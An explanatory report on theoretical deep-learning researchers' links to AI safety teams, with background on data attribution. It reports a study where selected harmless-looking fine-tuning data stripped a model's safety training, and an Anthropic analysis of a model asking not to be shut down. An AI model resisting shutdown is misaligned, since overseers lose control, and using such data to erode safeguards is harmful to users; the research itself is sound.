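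Suppose two training photographs have the gradient (1, 0), a third has (0, 1), and the new input has (1, 0). The third photograph gets a score of 0. The matrix in the middle divides the credit between the first two, because either could partly replace the other. If the model gives their correct labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the scores are 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the photograph that was harder for the model gets more credit.

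To check such scores, researchers retrain the model on random subsets of the data and compare the predicted changes in its outputs with the real ones. Park and colleagues found that TRAK, using a handful of trained models, could match methods that needed thousands. In 2025, Andrew Ilyas, who had co-written TRAK, and Logan Engstrom introduced MAGIC, which differentiates through every step of training instead of approximating the network at the end. When few examples were removed, MAGIC's predictions were nearly perfect, while those of existing methods were often only weakly correlated with the real changes. The linear approximation at the final weights therefore seems to lose much of the information about how training reached those weights. However, MAGIC takes a lot of computation, because each behaviour to be explained requires another pass back through the whole training run.

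Even a rough gradient comparison can be useful for safety. In 2024, Luxi He, Mengzhou Xia and Peter Henderson at Princeton used gradients and internal representations to find harmless-looking fine-tuning examples that resembled harmful ones. Fine-tuning on just 100 of these examples led a safety-trained model to comply with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with less than 20% after fine-tuning on randomly chosen examples. Many of the selected examples were lists or mathematics questions, which a person screening for harmful data would probably have approved.

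Company safety researchers also use data attribution, but the best-known case did not rely on TRAK. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions, an older statistical method, to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They approximated the curvature of the loss instead of using random projections. When they studied an answer in which a model asked not to be shut down, they found that the most influential training texts for the largest model included science fiction about an AI that resists being switched off. The year TRAK appeared, Aleksander Madry, another of its creators, became head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI has not described TRAK as part of that team's testing.

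## How close the theorists sat to safety teams

Google's physics-style theorists wrote papers with colleagues who studied robustness, but there is little sign that the leading theorists belonged to a safety team while they worked there. At Meta, a specialist in safe chatbots co-wrote one theory paper. Most of the evidence comes from author lists, company profiles and researchers' websites, which show who worked together far better than who reported to whom.

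### Google Brain before the merger

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in June 2016 and set out five practical research problems, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from breaking things on its way to a goal. None of its six authors came from the theory group. Amodei, Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Christiano was at Berkeley, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and John Schulman at OpenAI.

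In a conversation among Anthropic's founders, one recalls sitting next to Amodei at Brain. The theorists had little time to get to know him there, because Schoenholz and Gilmer arrived with the first residents in the month the paper came out, and Amodei left for OpenAI the same year. They had two years to work with Olah, who stayed until 2018.

The best-known later work by the paper's authors went in other directions. In 2017 Amodei and Christiano published a method for training an AI system from people's preferences, together with Tom Brown and three DeepMind researchers. The publications that Lee and Bahri list on their own websites include no small-team paper with any of the six. The nearest connection runs through Kaplan, who worked with Amodei at OpenAI and then wrote a theory of scaling laws with Bahri and Lee. (Lee also lists BIG-bench, a collection of language model tests with more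 than 400 authors, but sharing a list that long says almost nothing about who worked together.)

Judging by joint papers, the theorists at Brain were much closer to robustness researchers who studied adversarial examples than to alignment researchers. Schoenholz's co-authors on *Adversarial Spheres* included Ian Goodfellow, one of the first researchers to explain such examples, and Martin Wattenberg, who co-led People + AI Research, a Google group that tries to make AI easier to understand. In the same year, Sohl-Dickstein, Goodfellow and Gamaleldin Elsayed showed that a fixed pattern placed around an image could make a classifier do a different job, such as counting squares, with "goldfish" as its answer for two. Elsayed later helped write the arithmetic study.

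### DeepMind and the merged laboratory

DeepMind had its own safety researchers before the merger. In 2017 eight of them, including Jan Leike, Victoria Krakovna, Tom Everitt and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, released *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of simple games that test, for instance, whether an agent stops people from switching it off. None of the eight co-wrote DeepMind's papers on networks without normalisation or skip connections, but two theorists from Google Brain, then a separate laboratory, co-wrote one of the papers.

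Safety has separate leadership in the merged laboratory. Fortune (2026) identifies Dragan as head of AI safety and alignment, in a report on a statement in which more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of an early version of the signatures and job titles made by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), lists Krakovna and Everitt as still at Google, along with the leader of an "Amplified Oversight" team and an engineer in "Deep Alignment".

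Some alignment work happens outside these teams. Google Research describes Asma Ghandeharioun, of People + AI Research at Google DeepMind, as working on interpretability to align AI with human values. A theorist outside Dragan's part of the organisation could therefore still have done safety work.

The theorists' own descriptions of their work are mostly about subjects other than safety. According to a 2023 biography from ICLR, the machine learning conference, Sohl-Dickstein led a Brain team with interests in machine learning, physics and neuroscience. It lists his recent subjects as the theory of networks with very many parameters, learned optimisers and the capabilities of language models. Hron worked with Novak and Pennington as a doctoral student in that group. Lee moved to Google DeepMind's Path to AGI and Gemini teams, where he concentrated on the science of pretraining. The physicist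 Adam Brown, who leads Blueshift, is also a core contributor to Gemini, according to the Aspen Center for Physics.

The arithmetic study of November 2023 also looks like the work of a general language model group. Freeman and 29 colleagues wrote it, all under the name Google DeepMind. At least 17 of them also signed a December paper, *Beyond Human Data*, whose author list appears in ML Anthology. In that paper, a language model wrote many solutions to each problem, a program kept the correct ones, and the model trained on those. It aimed to make models better at mathematics and coding, not safer. Neither Shah nor Farquhar, who write the safety team's public summaries, was among the 30 people who signed the arithmetic study.

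Official pages are unreliable on finer detail. Google Research still described Bahri as "Research Scientist, Brain" in July 2026, more than three years after Brain had merged into Google DeepMind. Google's page for the 2019 wide-network paper by Lee and colleagues omits two of its seven authors, including Xiao, who shared first authorship with Lee. Google does not publish a full organisation chart, so outsiders cannot tell whether a theory lead and a safety lead ever had the same manager below the head of the laboratory. They also cannot tell how often theorists advised safety colleagues without being named as co-authors.

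### Seven authors of one paper

Seven people wrote that 2019 paper, and their later careers are a small sample of what happened to the theorists. The table lists the latest employer for which there is good evidence and one recent topic of published research for each of them.

| Author | Signed the 2023 arithmetic study | Latest well-documented employer | A recent subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaehoon Lee | Yes | Anthropic (2025) | How learning rates scale with width (2024) |
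| Lechao Xiao | Yes | Google DeepMind (2023) | Loss curves of models of different sizes (2025) |
| Samuel Schoenholz | No | OpenAI (January 2026) | Discovery of new materials (2023) |
| Yasaman Bahri | No | Google DeepMind (2026) | Internal representations of language models (2026) |
| Roman Novak | Yes | Google DeepMind (2023) | How learning rates scale with width (2024) |
| Jascha Sohl-Dickstein | Yes | Anthropic (July 2026) | Inconsistency in models' errors (2026) |
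| Jeffrey Pennington | Yes | Google DeepMind (2023) | Loss curves of models of different sizes (2025) |

The employers given for Xiao, Novak and Pennington come from the arithmetic study, so any of the three may have changed jobs since. The sample is also far from random, because it starts from a single paper by people who often worked together.

The five who wrote the arithmetic study worked together on at least one more paper. Xiao lists them all on *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024), which tested learning rate rules on models with up to about 27 billion parameters. The tests showed that, with the right learning rate for each layer, settings could carry over from small models to large ones under standard scaling as well as under µP, and that standard scaling did better. The paper often uses the word "alignment" to mean the degree to which a network's weights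 and the signals they multiply reinforce one another, so a keyword count would wrongly include it as safety research.

Xiao and Pennington continued in this direction, and neither their work nor Novak's described here was alignment work. In 2025, Xiao, Pennington and three colleagues reported that the loss curves of models of different sizes almost exactly coincide after a simple rescaling, provided that each model trains for the best length for its size. Novak's Google Research profile lists older work on sampling the weights of wide Bayesian networks. His team changed variables so that the distribution to sample from became simpler as the network widened, which produced up to 50 times as many useful samples.

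Sohl-Dickstein is the clear exception. He and Ethan Perez, whom the list of signatures describes as Anthropic's alignment team lead, were both coauthors with Hägele. This is documented joint work with a safety team, but it came after Sohl-Dickstein had left Google.

Schoenholz was also on the founding team of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up whose chief scientist, Schulman, is an author of *Concrete Problems*. The company had released only one product by January 2026, a tool for fine-tuning open models, according to Kahn and Goldman (2026) in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*. Schoenholz returned to OpenAI that month with Luke Metz, another co-author of *Adversarial Spheres*.

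### Meta's one joint paper

Emily Dinan had worked on safe conversation at Facebook AI Research for several years before she wrote about the theory of transformers with Yaida. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), she and three colleagues paid people to write offensive messages that a classifier would label harmless. They did this for three rounds, retraining the classifier each time on the messages it had missed. The later messages relied less on swear words and more on meaning, and the retrained classifier was better at detecting them.

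In 2021 Dinan and others sorted the dangers of chatbots into three kinds. A chatbot can produce harmful language itself, as Microsoft's Tay did in 2016. It can agree with a user's harmful message. It can also give unsafe advice when an expert is needed, such as in a medical emergency. This research fits the definition of a safety team's work, although it dealt with offence and bad advice rather than a model's hidden goals.

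Dinan, a specialist in dialogue safety, took up theory for one paper, a 2023 study of transformers with Yaida. The paper dealt with the start of training rather than the behaviour of chatbots. For the theory to have influenced dialogue safety, a later study in that field would have to use its equations, and no well-known study does. Meta listed Dinan among the core contributors to its Llama 3 models in 2024, so within a few years she had worked on safety, theory and ordinary model building.

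Meta has reorganised its safety staff more than once. In November 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to generative AI products. By July 2026 the signatories from Meta included a director of alignment and risk and researchers in preparedness, alignment and safety evaluation. Their titles are not evidence that anyone in these roles had worked with Yaida.

The best recent evidence of Yaida's employer is the transformer paper, which lists him at Meta. Roberts went from Salesforce to the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, and then to OpenAI. While at Sequoia he wrote *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) with Andrey Gromov of Meta and three others. They measured the angle between the signals entering and leaving a group of layers, removed the group that changed the signal least, and repaired the model with a little further training.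 Some language models could lose up to half of their layers before their answers to test questions became much worse. The measurement clearly derives from signal propagation theory, but its main practical use is to make models cheaper to run. At a Sequoia event in 2025, Roberts spoke about OpenAI's plans to put much more computing into reinforcement learning, which is also work on capability.

### Why the theorists moved

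Interest in safety explains Sohl-Dickstein's move fairly well. He published his essay on the hot mess theory in 2023, while still at Google, so he was thinking about misalignment before Anthropic employed him. In *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Sohl-Dickstein (2025) called safety research "quite small as a field still and also hugely important". He mentioned a safety project of his own, in which organisations of AI agents were more capable than single agents but generally less aligned. He also told his audience that where they chose to work was one of the small decisions that could shape AI's future.

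In the same talk, Sohl-Dickstein gave other reasons for choosing an employer. He advised researchers to ask what they had that others lacked, such as access to large-scale computing. His list of promising subjects put AI for science first, followed by the scientific study of AI models, including "statistical physics on AI models", and then safety. He did not explain his own move. His record is consistent with a sincere interest in safety, but a physicist who only wanted to experiment on the best models would also have had good reason to join Anthropic.

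Demand for skill in training large models more likely explains Lee's move to Anthropic, which he announced on his website in June 2024 without giving a reason. By then he specialized in pretraining. *Small-scale Proxies for Large-scale Transformer Training Instabilities*, the first of the selected papers on his website, shows how to reproduce the failures of large training runs in small models, which could save any developer a great deal of money. Anthropic needs that skill to build Claude, regardless of its views on risk. Lee may also care about safety, but his published work is not enough to tell.

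Accounts of Schoenholz's return to OpenAI focus mostly on pay and computing power. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that departures from Thinking Machines "have more to do with money than otherwise". Kahn and Goldman add that start-ups may have trouble getting enough chips. They also note that Schoenholz's new manager, Barret Zoph, would report to the executive in charge of OpenAI's applications rather than to its head of research, which may suggest an interest in products. None of this comes from Schoenholz, and the former researcher was unnamed and speaking about several people. Still, nothing in the account suggests that he moved to work on safety.

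Yao (2025), a researcher outside the sample, writes in *My infant year as an AI researcher* of leaving theoretical physics mostly to find a field with "more chances for young people". Yao joined Anthropic from a postdoctoral position at Berkeley, then resigned in September 2025 to go to Google DeepMind, so a physicist can also leave the company best known for its concern with safety.

Freedom to publish was the other reason. Carlini, who studies attacks on machine learning systems, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic because he wanted to do security research openly. In *career update*, he writes that getting papers approved at DeepMind had become so difficult that he could no longer do the work he thought most important. Willison (2025), in *5th March 2025*, connects this difficulty with the period after the merger with Google Brain. Carlini's concern about safety cannot be separated from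 an ordinary complaint about working conditions, and the same may be true of others who have said less.

### What an employer reveals

Anthropic's hiring of a theorist is evidence that the theory helps alignment only if the company would have been less likely to hire that person if it didn't. Anthropic has other reasons to hire people who understand training. Lee and Sohl-Dickstein both have the title "Member of Technical Staff", which many of their colleagues share regardless of what they work on. Readers can't infer much about a person's job from a signature on the 2026 statement either. In akrolsmir's copy, 533 of the 1,134 signatories are from Anthropic, including a recruiter and an account executive.

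Looking only at where theorists work can also miss a connection to safety research. Bahri stayed at Google, but her research has moved towards interpretability researchers' question of why models represent ideas as they do. The bibliography dblp lists three of her papers from 2026 on the internal workings of neural networks. One of them, *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, is about patterns such as the circle that the months of the year form in language models' representations.

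The mathematics is close to what a physicist would use for a ring of identical atoms. Suppose that how often two months appear together in text depends only on how many months apart they are. In a table of these frequencies, each row is then the row above moved one place along. The natural patterns of such a table are waves, a constant one first and then a sine and a cosine that complete one cycle per year. A model that keeps the sine and the cosine gives month number k the coordinates

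(cos(30° × k), sin(30° × k))

and the twelve months lie on a circle, with January opposite July. The explanation comes from the statistics of the text, so it covers what a trained network has learned.

A result like this could help a safety team decide whether to look for a direction or a curve inside a model. No team has publicly credited it with changing a test or a monitoring method, and Bahri's seminar biography describes the work as physics of learning, not as safety. Lee is the one who joined Anthropic, but this result still bears more directly on interpretability than the pretraining papers on Lee's website.
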